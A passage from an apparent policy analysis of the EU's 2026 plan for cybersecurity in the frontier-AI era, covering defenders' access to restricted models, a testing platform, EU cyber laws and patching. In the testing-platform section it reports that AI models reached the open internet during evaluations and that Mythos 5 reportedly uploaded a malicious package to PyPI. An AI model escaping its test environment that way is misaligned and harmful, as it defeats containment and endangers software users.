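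CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so a company that shows it a weakness may also be showing it to the officials who imposed the June export block. This makes the description "without regulatory power" less reassuring for developers.

The AI Office already works with both institutes in the Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments founded it in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, and its members include Canada, Japan and Singapore. It has no authority over companies, but its members compare methods and run joint tests, which in 2025 included tests of AI agents for cybersecurity risks. Sharing methods could save the EU capacity from repeating years of work, but it does not give a member access to another member's models. In the autumn Virkkunen called for closer cooperation among national AI safety bodies, and the EU backed a proposal by Finland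 and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

### Whether developers avoid regulators

Bertuzzi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred to have AISI evaluate their models because it has no regulatory power. This motive is plausible, since a company risks less by showing an unfinished model to a research institute than to an office that can fine it 3% of its turnover. The order in which European bodies got access to Mythos is also consistent with this motive.

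Other facts fit this explanation less well. Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* reports that OpenAI offered model access in May to the Commission, which would soon be able to fine the company, while Anthropic had made no similar offer despite at least four meetings. If regulatory power were decisive, both companies should have held back. ENISA is an even better test because it has no power over AI providers, yet it still waited until September for Mythos 5.

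AISI also had experienced staff and working relationships with the companies well before the AI Office could enforce anything. A developer that only wanted the most competent test would probably have made the same choice. Fear of regulation may have contributed, but the public record does not show that it was the main reason.

Choosing AISI also does not necessarily keep a company's test results from the AI Office. A provider that has signed the Code of Practice must give the Office any available reports from its outside evaluators, wherever those evaluators are based. It could ask for an informal briefing instead of a written report, but it would then have less evidence that it had met its duties. The same rule would apply to reports from the EU capacity, so even if the capacity promised never to fine providers, it could not promise to keep its findings from officials who can.

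## Access for European defenders: the blueprint and the testing platform

ENISA obtained Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026, more than three months after the company offered it a place in Project Glasswing. The Commission wants other European defenders to get such models faster and on predictable terms. Key Action 2 is the Blueprint, guidance on how providers can give European organisations structured access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. Key Action 3 is a platform where organisations can try out such models without risk to real systems. Both are due by the end of 2026. By early December the Commission did not appear to have published the Blueprint or opened the platform.

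The European Commission wants clear criteria because providers often don't explain how they choose who gets a restricted model. An electricity company that doesn't know a provider's requirements can't prepare to meet them, and may still be waiting for access when attackers get a comparable model. Foreign governments can also decide who gets a model, as the United States did in June.

### What the Blueprint should contain

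The Commission promises that the Blueprint will set out separate criteria for granting access to each type of organisation, and gives five examples: EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity companies and researchers. The Blueprint would also describe how to identify the organisations that belong to each type. A ministry is easy to identify, but a small security company or a university group is harder because an attacker could imitate or infiltrate it.

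The Commission mostly uses "should" when describing the remaining contents of the Blueprint. It says the Blueprint should include security conditions so that access does not create undue risk. The plan gives no details, but the conditions would presumably cover who may use the model and how an organisation stores the unpatched flaws it finds.

The Blueprint should also include a "mechanism to streamline the provision of access". This could be a single European office that checks applicants, a list of organisations approved in advance, or just a standard application form, which would leave all the checking to the provider. Providers would also use the mechanism to give early notice of planned access programmes, and organisations that already have a model would use it to share what they learn. For example, a grid operator could warn others that a model often raises false alarms about a certain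 kind of equipment.

Finally, the Blueprint should say what happens at EU level if a provider or a foreign government restricts or withdraws a model.

The Commission also makes a weaker promise on joint procurement, in which several governments buy through one contract. It will "explore" this with the Member States for cases where Europe needs timely access to frontier AI "for general use", which suggests that it has more than cybersecurity in mind. Price is probably not the main obstacle for defenders. Anthropic's search of the OpenBSD operating system cost under $20,000, so a hundred organisations could each run a search of that size for less than $2 million in total. A joint contract would be more useful if it secured terms that a single buyer can't get, such as notice before a withdrawal or a right to later versions.

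### How a grid operator would get access

Suppose the company running a country's high-voltage electricity grid wants to use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in the software that controls its substations. The table shows who makes each decision in the process.

| Decision | Who makes it now | What the Blueprint could add |
|---|---|---|
| When to announce an access programme | The provider, which may show the US government the model up to 30 days before release | Earlier notice for Europeans |
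| Whether the operator qualifies | The provider | Common criteria and a way to confirm who the operator is |
| Whether the operator's security is good enough | The provider | Common security conditions |
| Whether organisations outside the United States may have the model | Washington, by export control or informal request, and the provider | Nothing |
| What the operator pays and how much of its work the provider can see | The provider, by contract | Nothing promised |
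| Whether the operator gets the next version | The provider, possibly after consulting Washington | Nothing promised |
| Whether to end access | The provider or Washington | A plan for what EU bodies do next |

The operator has a reasonable chance of convincing a provider to grant it access, since Anthropic's June expansion of Glasswing included power companies. The Blueprint could speed up the checks, because a national authority already supervises the operator and could quickly confirm facts that a company in San Francisco would need weeks to establish.

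Washington's role is harder to deal with because the operator may not know about it. In July, while Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government about foreign access to Mythos 5, the operator could have met every criterion and still been refused, unable to tell whether Anthropic or a US official was responsible.

The operator may also be the wrong applicant. Grid companies usually buy their control software and often don't have its source code. The software's maker could search it more thoroughly and would have to write the patch anyway. Project Glasswing began largely with companies that make software, but the Commission's five examples do not include software makers. The list is not exhaustive, so the Blueprint could still include them.

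### How ENISA got Mythos 5

ENISA's experience gives some idea of how long access takes without a Blueprint. Press reports in July that the agency already had Mythos were premature. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA is allowed to use the model only for defence.

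OpenAI had given ENISA access to its models more quickly than Anthropic. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, reports that ENISA received GPT-5.6-Cyber and then GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web reports that ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, whereas access to Mythos took five months.

That comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because it counts from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, while OpenAI was adding a new model to an existing arrangement. Counting from the release of Mythos 5 on 9 June, the wait was about 93 days. The export block was in force for 18 of them, so it directly accounts for only about a fifth of the delay. The rest was spent agreeing terms, waiting while Anthropic coordinated with Washington, or both. Anthropic declined to comment to Techzine, so outsiders can't say how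 much each contributed.

By then Mythos 5 was no longer the newest version. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1, with improvements in cybersecurity and biology, on 1 September for verified organisations only, according to the French trade site BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). ENISA did not receive it, and an insider told Techzine that Britain's AISI had not either, which suggests Anthropic was not singling out the EU. By early December ENISA did not appear to have announced access to Mythos 5.1 or its successor, Mythos 5.2. The September confirmation also came too early to cover GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer OpenAI model that AISI reported on in December.

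The Next Web reports that the Commission and Anthropic have not disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing. If safeguards stop the model from writing exploits, ENISA's tests will understate what an attacker could do with an unrestricted copy.

The Next Web and BDM are probably wrong to present the access as an application of Article 55 of the AI Act, which they describe as letting regulators examine models directly. Article 55 sets duties for providers, and the power to demand access for an evaluation belongs to the Commission, not ENISA. Regnier attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, which sounds like a negotiated agreement.

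Political pressure may still have helped. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six groups wrote to Virkkunen asking for ENISA to be given access. The Commission's powers under the AI Act also took effect five weeks before the announcement. The Commission has not said whether either made a difference.

### Why a provider would follow voluntary guidance

The best argument for the Blueprint is that it could save providers work. There are hundreds of thousands of potential users, and Anthropic can't easily check whether a small company in Slovenia really runs a water network, or whether the applicant still works there, but a national authority can. If European bodies did these checks, a provider could admit more applicants with the same staff, and could explain why it had admitted someone who later misused the model. But the provider would have to trust the checks of 27 countries,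 and a single bad admission might end that trust.

The AI Act is a weaker incentive, because a provider can also comply by giving no Europeans access to its models. The Record attributes the EU's leverage to its regulation and its market of about 450 million customers. But shutting a provider out of that market would also take its models away from the defenders the plan is meant to help.

Competition may achieve more, because once ENISA uses OpenAI's models, Anthropic gains little safety by withholding a comparable one and risks losing customers. OpenAI's offer in May preceded Anthropic's by a few weeks, though this doesn't prove that one caused the other. The incentive depends on at least two providers being near the frontier and on the US government allowing both to sell abroad.

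### What contingency measures could do against an export control

The plan does not specify what the contingency measures would be. No European measure could have kept Mythos 5 running on 12 June, because Anthropic controlled the servers it ran on and would have had to break US law to obey an EU order to continue.

In *Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council, says the block on Anthropic's models made real the "kill switch" that earlier warnings had described, and gives two precedents. In October 2019, Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an executive order by President Trump. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under US sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services. The council thinks a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services such as office software is unlikely, but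 sees the block as a significant further step.

Europe can prepare a substitute. The June order covered only Anthropic's two newest models, so defenders could have switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But by 26 June OpenAI was also holding back its newest model, GPT-5.6, at the US government's request. A second American provider therefore offers good protection if a company decides to withhold a model, but little if the US government does.

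Open-weight models are safer in this respect, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a defender has downloaded. With the lag of four to seven months and the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated, a defender who fell back on an open-weight model could expect it to handle tasks very roughly 36% to 55% as long as before. However, several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and some grid operators would not want to rely on them.

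The Commission could also prepare to ask for an exemption. In June the Commerce Department let a list of US organisations use Mythos 5 again before anyone else. Europe had no comparable list of vetted organisations to put forward. If the Blueprint produced one, with security conditions attached, the Commission could send it to Washington on the first day of another block. The department could still refuse, but it would be denying access to named hospitals and grid operators in allied countries. Of the possible measures, this looks the most likely to restore access to the blocked model itself.

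The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group on frontier AI to settle such disputes before they lead to a block. It considers the existing international export control regimes too slow, because they decide by consensus and take a long time to update their lists. It also argues that US controls on frontier AI can't work without allies such as Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which are crucial to producing advanced chips. This gives Europe some bargaining power in negotiating common rules, but that power would be hard to use in a dispute that lasts 18 days.

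The harm from a short block depends on what the defender is doing. An 18-day pause in the search for new flaws would do limited damage, because large organisations usually take longer than that to install a patch. A team that relies on the model during an attack can't wait that long. Contingency planning should therefore start with incident response, where even an inferior model that is ready to use would be more useful than a promise to restore the better one.

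### Whether the Blueprint is worth having

The Blueprint does not change who holds the power. Bertuzzi rightly writes that the initiative exposes Europe's dependency and that Brussels "is reduced to negotiating access with the US". But Europe has to negotiate with or without a Blueprint, and 27 governments and thousands of companies would probably do worse negotiating separately. Clear criteria would also make it easier to notice when a provider turns down an organisation that meets them.

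Timing is a more serious problem. ENISA got its first Mythos model five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, about as long as open-weight models have recently taken to catch up with closed ones. The model it received was newer than the one announced in April, so the effort was not wasted. But a hospital or grid operator that waited as long for each model would have little head start left. The Blueprint would therefore be most useful if it settled who was eligible before a model came out, leaving only the decision about that model.

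Wider access also creates security risks. Every organisation admitted has login details and builds up a list of unrepaired flaws in its own systems. An attacker who broke into the least secure member could steal the list and use the login details. Strict security conditions would reduce this risk but exclude many small hospitals and water companies, which have the fewest specialists and perhaps need access most.

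One option is to admit cybersecurity companies, which are among the Commission's five examples, and have them search for flaws on behalf of small operators. A provider would then vet one company instead of fifty hospitals. But that company would hold details of the unpatched flaws in all fifty, which would make it a very attractive target.

### The testing platform

An organisation that has obtained a capable model still has to find out whether it can trust the model on its own systems. A grid operator that used an AI agent to defend its control network, for example, could accidentally cause a blackout. The platform would let the operator test the agent first on a simulated network, or cyber range, where mistakes don't affect real systems.

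ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are to run the platform with other bodies, such as CERT-EU, Europol and national authorities. ENISA, in coordination with the Joint Research Centre, would decide who may take part. The Commission plans to adapt existing cyber ranges where it can and build new ones only for sectors that have none. Companies could contribute their own simulated environments and might receive aggregated results in return. Virkkunen named finance, energy, health, transport and public administration as sectors that would benefit.

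Participants must bring their own access to a model, which in practice means an access key, a code that identifies a customer to the provider's servers. They also pay their own costs, use their own tools and remain responsible for their testing methods. The Commission therefore does not have to buy models or negotiate with providers on everyone's behalf, and organisations can test any model they can get. But the grid operator from the earlier example could test Mythos 5 on the platform only if Anthropic had already given it access. Otherwise it would have to use generally available or open-weight models. A small hospital might have neither a key for a restricted model nor the staff to design a test.

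The arrangement also makes the results hard to compare. If one operator finds 40 flaws with one model and another finds 10 with a different model, the difference could come from the models, the tools, the computing budget or the testers' skill. ENISA is supposed to combine the results, but it will learn little about which model suits which job unless participants agree on some common tasks and spending limits. AISI gives every model the same budget for this reason.

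Tests of a closed model such as Mythos 5 are hard to contain because the model runs on its provider's servers or on an American cloud service. A cyber range that uses it can't be fully isolated, since it has to allow traffic to and from the model while blocking everything else. On 9 September, the day before ENISA's access became public, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured evaluations. According to The Next Web, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, while BDM reports only an attempt. Because a grid operator has far less experience with these models than Anthropic does, the incident is a good argument for a shared environment run by specialists and against leaving each participant responsible for its own methods.

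The Commission distinguishes testing on the platform from evaluating a model's risks, which is the job of the separate evaluation capacity under Key Action 1. A grid operator using the platform would want to know whether the model finds real flaws in a simulated substation, suggests repairs that keep the power on and stays within the limits it was given. A risk evaluator could use the same substation to find out whether the model would help an intruder attack it, and whether its safeguards would hold. A model that refuses every request for an exploit might do well in the risk evaluation but poorly in the operator's test. The Commission says the two kinds of testing require different skills and resources, and that the platform does not aim to check compliance with the AI Act.

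If the Joint Research Centre upgrades its existing platform, as the plan allows, ENISA could first open it for tests on ordinary software and add simulated hospitals and power grids later. ENISA could also start with its own access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which would at least give the first participants something to compare their results with.

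## Duties of critical sectors and product makers under EU cybersecurity law

Many European hospitals, power companies and software makers will face attackers who use AI before they can use a restricted model themselves. The action plan's second pillar aims to prepare them, mainly through four cybersecurity laws that the EU adopted between 2022 and 2024. The European Commission calls the EU's legal framework robust to new technologies and threats "if implemented effectively". In December 2026, effective implementation was still very uncertain. The law requiring product makers to repair flaws would not apply in full for another year, and 45% of the IT service providers in an ENISA survey had taken more than three months to install critical patches.

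### The four laws

| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, through national law | Managing cyber risks and reporting significant incidents | 18 October 2024 |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Managing and testing IT systems, controlling IT suppliers, reporting major incidents | 17 January 2025 |
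| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software sold in the EU | Reporting exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, and later also secure design and repair | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 in full |
| Cyber Solidarity Act | Mainly EU bodies and governments | Helping each other prepare for and respond to large attacks | 4 February 2025 |

NIS2 covers 18 sectors. It rates 11 as highly critical, including energy, health, banking and drinking water. The other seven include food, chemicals and postal services. Organisations must handle vulnerabilities, check suppliers and take other security measures in proportion to their risks. The most important organisations can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

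Financial firms follow DORA, which is stricter and more detailed, instead of the matching parts of NIS2. For example, larger firms must have testers carry out a realistic attack on their live systems at least every three years.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software in them, from baby monitors to operating systems. From December 2027, makers must ensure that the products they sell have no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must provide free security updates, normally for at least five years.

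The Cyber Solidarity Act created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security firms that governments can call on during a serious attack. ENISA runs it under an agreement with the Commission, according to ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026). Governments can convert unused emergency services, which the EU pays for in advance, into preventive ones, such as the vulnerability scanning that the action plan encourages.

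### A flaw in a hospital's infusion pumps

In a hypothetical case, an Italian company makes a small network module. A German company builds the module into infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients, and a Belgian hospital owns 300 of the pumps. A researcher using AI finds a flaw in the module and tells the Italian company.

At this point nobody has to inform an authority, because the Cyber Resilience Act requires reports only on "actively exploited" vulnerabilities. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the definition, which requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. A flaw that only a researcher has found does not have to be reported, however dangerous it is.

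Then attackers find the same flaw. At 09:00 on Monday the Italian company receives proof that they are using it. At 15:00 on Wednesday the hospital notices that intruders have stopped some of its pumps. Two clocks are now running:

| | Italian module maker | Belgian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Cyber Resilience Act | NIS2, through Belgian law |
| Clock starts | Monday 09:00 | Wednesday 15:00 |
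| Early warning (24 hours) | Tuesday 09:00 | Thursday 15:00 |
| Fuller notification (72 hours) | Thursday 09:00 | Saturday 15:00 |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |
| Recipient | Italy's national response team and ENISA | Belgium's national response team or supervisor |

A national response team, or CSIRT, is the public body that helps organisations deal with cyberattacks. The module maker files its report once, on ENISA's Single Reporting Platform. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), the Italian CSIRT then forwards it to its counterparts in every country where the module is on sale. These reports go only to authorities, although Brombach describes them as public.

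In the best case, the Belgian team hears from Italy on Tuesday and warns hospitals, which disconnect their pumps from the network before the attack on Wednesday afternoon. To do this, the team has to know which hospitals own pumps containing the module. The module maker must also inform affected users, but its customer is the German pump maker, so it may not know of the hospital.

The pump maker knows exactly where its pumps are, but it has more time to report. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, which have their own regulation. That regulation generally gives the pump maker up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 days if a patient has died and two days if there is a serious threat to public health. In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the medical device rules to add a duty to report exploited vulnerabilities.

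If the attackers had used the module to get into a bank, DORA would require the bank to send its first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after noticing it. If the attack spread to many hospitals, the Belgian authorities could ask the Cybersecurity Reserve for help, but a hospital cannot apply by itself.

The hospital may have to file a separate data protection report within 72 hours if the intruders took patients' data. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would let organisations send their NIS2, DORA and data protection reports through a single entry point run by ENISA. The package would also extend the data protection deadline to 96 hours but leave the NIS2 and DORA deadlines unchanged. These changes would reduce the hospital's paperwork during an attack but would not speed up repairs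 to its pumps.

### Who has to repair the pumps

In December 2026, the module maker has to report the attacks within 24 hours, but the Cyber Resilience Act does not yet require it to write a patch. The duty to fix vulnerabilities begins on 11 December 2027 and covers products placed on the market from that date, as well as older products that a maker substantially modifies. The reporting duty already covers older products. Until 11 December 2027, a maker can therefore report attacks on time and leave the flaw unfixed without breaking the Act, although its contracts with customers may be stricter.

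The pump maker must act if its pumps have become unsafe. It has to integrate the new module software into the pump's software and check that the pumps still deliver the right dose. The hospital generally can't do this itself, because that would mean altering a certified medical device.

Once a tested update exists, NIS2 requires the hospital to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures but sets no fixed deadline. A more detailed 2024 regulation requires cloud companies, IT service providers and some other digital firms to install patches within a "reasonable time". They may skip a patch that would do more harm than good, as long as they document why.

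A fixed deadline for patching is possible. In 2021 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to patch newly catalogued vulnerabilities that attackers were already using, by default within two weeks. But rushing a patch to an infusion pump could be dangerous, so pumps need a much longer deadline than office computers should get.

Another advantage of the EU's flexible wording is that supervisors can demand faster patching as attackers get faster, without waiting for a new law. The action plan uses this flexibility. It demands that supervisors consider advanced AI, and tells operators to patch more often and be able to patch complex systems rapidly. But it doesn't specify how quickly operators must patch, so a hospital can't know whether it complies until a supervisor gives its view.

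### How far governments and companies apply the laws

EU governments had until 17 October 2024 to turn NIS2 into national law, and most missed the deadline. In May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 member states, including Germany, France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands. Such a warning is the last step before the Commission can take a country to court. Germany's law took effect in December 2025.

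The action plan still urges governments to put the rules into national law "as a matter of urgency", almost 21 months after the deadline. This wording suggests that some countries had still not done so, though the plan does not name them. A hospital in one of these countries follows older national rules, which may not cover it.

The Cyber Resilience Act is a regulation, so makers' reporting duties began in every EU country on 11 September 2026. ENISA opened the Single Reporting Platform that day. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, describes a rather basic first version. Makers have to enter each report by hand in a web form because their systems can't connect to the platform. The platform works only in English, and a maker that picks the wrong national team may have to resubmit its report.

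The platform will accept voluntary reports only in a later phase, so the researcher in the example could not have used it to warn anyone about the flaw before the attacks. By early December ENISA did not appear to have published how many reports it had received, so outsiders can't tell whether makers are reporting on time or whether many are still unaware of their duty to report.

ENISA's *2026 Report on the State of Cybersecurity in the Union*, published on 10 November 2026, includes a survey of IT service providers. Zorz (2026), in *EU cyber scores look healthy*, reports that 43% of these providers had carried out no cybersecurity assessments in a year. They run systems for other organisations, so one provider that is slow to patch can leave many hospitals or town halls open to attack at once. NIS2 covers these providers, so the problem is not a gap in the law.

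ENISA's scores for countries look much better, averaging 71.53 out of 100 in its EU Cybersecurity Index, with 22 countries between 60 and 80, two above and three below. EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026) reports ENISA's finding that Europe's overall position has improved. The index can't confirm this, because ENISA changed its method, so the new scores can't be compared with those of 2024, as Zorz notes.

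The index also measures mainly national policy. Countries score 89.91 on how critical organisations manage risks from their suppliers, yet 37% of the organisations surveyed said this was the hardest part of NIS2 to implement. More than a third of those outside banking felt mostly unprepared. Banks felt better prepared, but this is weak evidence that DORA's more detailed rules work, since banks also have more money and had strict supervisors long before DORA.

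### How fast attackers use a new flaw

According to ENISA's November report, as summarised by Zorz, a working attack can follow the disclosure of a flaw within days, and sometimes within hours or minutes. ENISA's July guidance cites a figure of 15 minutes from industry research.

These figures describe what attackers can do rather than what they usually do. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that the public records are too poor to support a reliable average, and ENISA does not offer a better one. Much of the research comes from security companies, which also sell products marketed as making defence faster.

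Uncertainty about how quickly attackers can exploit a flaw after a patch is released does not matter much for an organisation that takes 90 days to install the patch. It is exposed for 88 days if attackers need two days, and for 76 if they need two weeks.

How quickly attackers exploit a vulnerability matters much more to an organisation that already patches quickly. A company that installs critical patches within a week is fairly safe if attackers usually need five days or more. If they need 15 minutes, even patching the same evening is too late, and the company has to rely on other measures, such as blocking traffic to the vulnerable program. Better data on how long attackers usually take would therefore help the best-prepared organisations decide where to spend their money.

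Slow patching was already harmful before the AI models of 2026. The *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026*, which ENISA (2026) dates to September, covers attacks in 2025. It describes exploiting vulnerabilities, both new ones and ones with a patch available, as a common way to gain unauthorised access, at 60.4%. ENISA has not yet included AI in its assessment of the EU's overall threat level, which stayed at "substantial" for the two years to July 2026. At this level, serious disruption of critical organisations is a realistic possibility.

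### ENISA's guidance

ENISA delivered its first guidance under Key Action 4 on 7 July, the day the Commission adopted the plan. ENISA dates the first draft of this guidance, *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era*, to 4 May (ENISA, 2026), so it was a response to Mythos Preview that the Commission later made one of the plan's measures. ENISA promised to expand the guidance and align it with the plan, but by early December did not appear to have published a new version.

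ENISA describes an "authority gap" in many large organisations, where a committee has to approve each change to an important system. The committee may meet once a week, while an attack can take minutes. ENISA expects that some critical service providers will have to let patches install automatically and accept that an update will occasionally break something.

This is hard to reconcile with ENISA's other advice to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. An organisation could follow both by deciding in advance which systems may update themselves. It could allow this for staff laptops, where a failed update would mean a few lost hours of work, but not for infusion pumps, where it could harm a patient.

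ENISA also expects far more vulnerabilities to reach the people who have to sort them. One unnamed company told the agency that it recorded about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. After it began using frontier AI tools, the number rose to about 500 a day. This is one company's account, and the first search of old code probably finds flaws that had built up over years, so the daily number should fall once the company has worked through them. But even a short burst at that rate would overwhelm a team used to handling five or six a day.

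ENISA recommends two existing tools for coping with the number of vulnerabilities. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates how likely attackers are to use a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange is a standard way for a maker to declare whether a flaw in a component affects its product. The German pump maker could use it to tell hospitals that the flaw affects one of its models but not another, which never runs the faulty part of the module's software. Hospitals could then leave the second model alone.

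ENISA acknowledges that ranking flaws one by one can understate the danger of minor flaws that attackers combine into a serious attack. AI models are good at this technique, called chaining. A hospital that patches only high-scoring flaws may leave open all the flaws an attacker needs for a chain. Ranking is still better than patching flaws in the order they arrive, but it becomes less reliable as attackers' models improve.

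ENISA's advice to defenders is ambitious. It wants them to detect and respond to intrusions in under ten minutes and to run AI-based detection on every computer. A large bank might manage this, but many critical sectors are less mature. MLex's *EU critical sectors boost cybersecurity, some remain in risk zone* (2026) reports that ENISA's yearly review, in May, rated health, drinking water, railways, public administration and IT service management below average in maturity. The rating for IT service management fits the survey results.

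A table of reasonable patching times for different kinds of equipment would have been more useful to a hospital in this position. It would also have given supervisors a common idea of what "appropriate" means in NIS2. ENISA could still add such a table when it revises the guidance.

ENISA warns national authorities that many organisations may report serious incidents at the same time, and that a national team could run out of people to handle them. It recommends deciding beforehand which incidents to handle first, arranging for private companies to help, and testing the arrangements in exercises. It also wants national teams to scan critical infrastructure for vulnerabilities, which would help organisations that don't have the staff to do it.

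AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, whereas ENISA had expected them to take nine to 12 months to match it. Organisations that planned around ENISA's figure may therefore have about half as much time as they thought.

### Databases and disclosure policies

Most of the work on vulnerability management under Key Action 5 concerns two systems that ENISA runs. The EU Vulnerability Database is a public catalogue of known flaws, which ENISA set up as NIS2 requires. The Single Reporting Platform holds confidential reports on flaws that attackers are using. Once such a flaw is public and has a fix available, ENISA adds it to the database in agreement with the product's maker.

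The Commission wants both systems to exchange data more easily with national and global databases. The most important of these is the CVE programme, which gives each publicly known vulnerability a number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The US government funds the programme, and its contract nearly lapsed in April 2025. ENISA has since become a "root" in the programme, overseeing other organisations that assign these numbers. This gives Europe more influence over the programme and some experience to draw on if American funding stops.

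More AI-found flaws will strain the two systems differently. The public database must record every new flaw that gets a number, so a company that finds 500 a day puts a strain on it. The reporting platform receives reports only of flaws that attackers already exploit, so its workload will grow with the number of attacks. A web form is adequate as long as each maker has few reports to file, and ENISA has said that it may let makers' systems connect directly in a later phase.

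ENISA writes in its guidance that it hopes to combine data from both systems with incident reports under NIS2. For instance, if makers of pumps, lifts and water meters all reported attacks in the same week, ENISA could notice that their products contain the same Italian module. A single maker or national team would be less likely to see the connection.

Collecting such reports in one place also makes the platform a target, because an intruder could learn about flaws that have no patch. At least one attacker already knows each flaw, but a leak could spread that knowledge to many more. The Act therefore allows delays in exceptional circumstances. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a national team can hold back a report from its counterparts on justified security grounds. In the example, holding back the report would guard against further leaks but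 might keep the Belgian hospital from learning about the flaw on Tuesday.

Key Action 5 also covers national policies on coordinated disclosure. NIS2 requires each country to have such a policy and to choose a response team that can mediate between people who find vulnerabilities and the makers of the affected products. The Commission wants countries to update their policies, the NIS Cooperation Group to revise its guidance, and the EU to review the international standards behind the policies. It does not say what should change, and by early December the group did not appear to have published new guidance.

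People who find security flaws often give product makers 90 days before publishing the details. When a flaw took an expert months to find, the finder could reasonably hope that nobody else would find it in that time. With capable AI models widely available, attackers may find it within days, so each week's delay in publishing leaves users exposed without their knowledge. This is a good argument for shorter periods.

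But publication also helps attackers, and attacks can rise sharply after it. A shorter period suits an online service, which its maker can repair for everyone in an afternoon. For the infusion pumps, where three organisations have to act one after the other, a shorter period would probably let attackers read the details before the hospital had an update. Different periods for different kinds of products would be more sensible than a single shorter one, though finders and makers would then argue about which applies.

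### Old and certified equipment

The Commission's claim that existing law is sufficient is fairly convincing for equipment that still gets updates. The IT providers that take three months to patch are already subject to NIS2, and a supervisor can tell them that three months is too long. Stricter enforcement would improve matters sooner than a new law, which would depend on the same supervisors and on the same governments that were late with the last one.

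The claim is much weaker for equipment that nobody can patch quickly, or at all. A water company that bought a pump controller in 2025 may plan to use it until 2045, but the maker might end support in 2032. Even after December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will not oblige the maker to repair flaws in that controller unless the maker substantially modifies it. Even fully implemented, the Act would therefore give owners of decades' worth of older equipment no right to updates.

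AI makes such equipment easier to attack. Old programs often stay in use because few people understand them well enough to replace them, and that lack of understanding has also discouraged attackers. ENISA notes that AI can help people analyse old code and search it for flaws more quickly. The network company Cisco argues that attackers' tools will soon find and exploit weaknesses in permanently exposed devices without human help. Cisco sells replacements for old network devices, but its argument is sound, because a flaw in a device that gets no updates can be exploited for as long as the device is in use.

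ENISA maintains that old systems can be defended. An operator can put them on a separate part of the network, switch off functions it does not need, monitor traffic for anything unusual and replace the riskiest machines first. NIS2 allows such measures because it requires appropriate protection, not patches specifically. The Belgian hospital could comply by disconnecting its pumps from the internet while it waits for an update.

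These measures give operators more time, but they also create work. Nurses may have to set each disconnected pump by hand, and someone has to maintain the separate network for years. An intruder who arrives through a trusted supplier's software, a route ENISA specifically warns about, may already be inside that network. Operators with the oldest equipment also tend to have the fewest specialists.

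Certified equipment usually does get updates eventually, but testing delays them. The testing is needed because forcing hospitals to install untested updates could harm more patients than the attacks would. Makers could shorten the wait by preparing tests in advance and designing products so that a change to the network software cannot affect the dose a device delivers. The Cyber Resilience Act will encourage secure design in most products from December 2027, but it excludes medical devices, which have their own regulation.

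An operator can eliminate the risk from unsupported equipment only by replacing it. NIS2 can push a hospital or water company to do so, but neither the directive nor the action plan funds the new equipment.

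## Repairing open source software with AI

AI now finds flaws in open source software faster than anyone repairs them. By November 2026, a patch was known for only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, the people who look after open source projects. To address this backlog, the Action Plan includes a campaign in which outside organisations help maintainers (Key Action 6) and a Grand Challenge, a competition to build AI that helps with repairs (Key Action 7). The European Commission promised to launch both by the end of 2026, but by early December it did not appear to have launched either.

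### Why the plan starts with open source

A single open source component can be part of thousands of products. When its maintainer repairs a flaw, hospitals, banks and power companies can all benefit if they install the new version. But many projects depend on unpaid or underpaid solo maintainers, according to Neowin's *Europe considers a massive fund to fix open source software's silent crisis*.

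The European Commission supports its choice with two figures from a 2026 report by Black Duck, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tools for finding flaws in open source components. Black Duck's yearly reports draw largely on code it audits for mergers and takeovers, which is not a representative sample of critical infrastructure.

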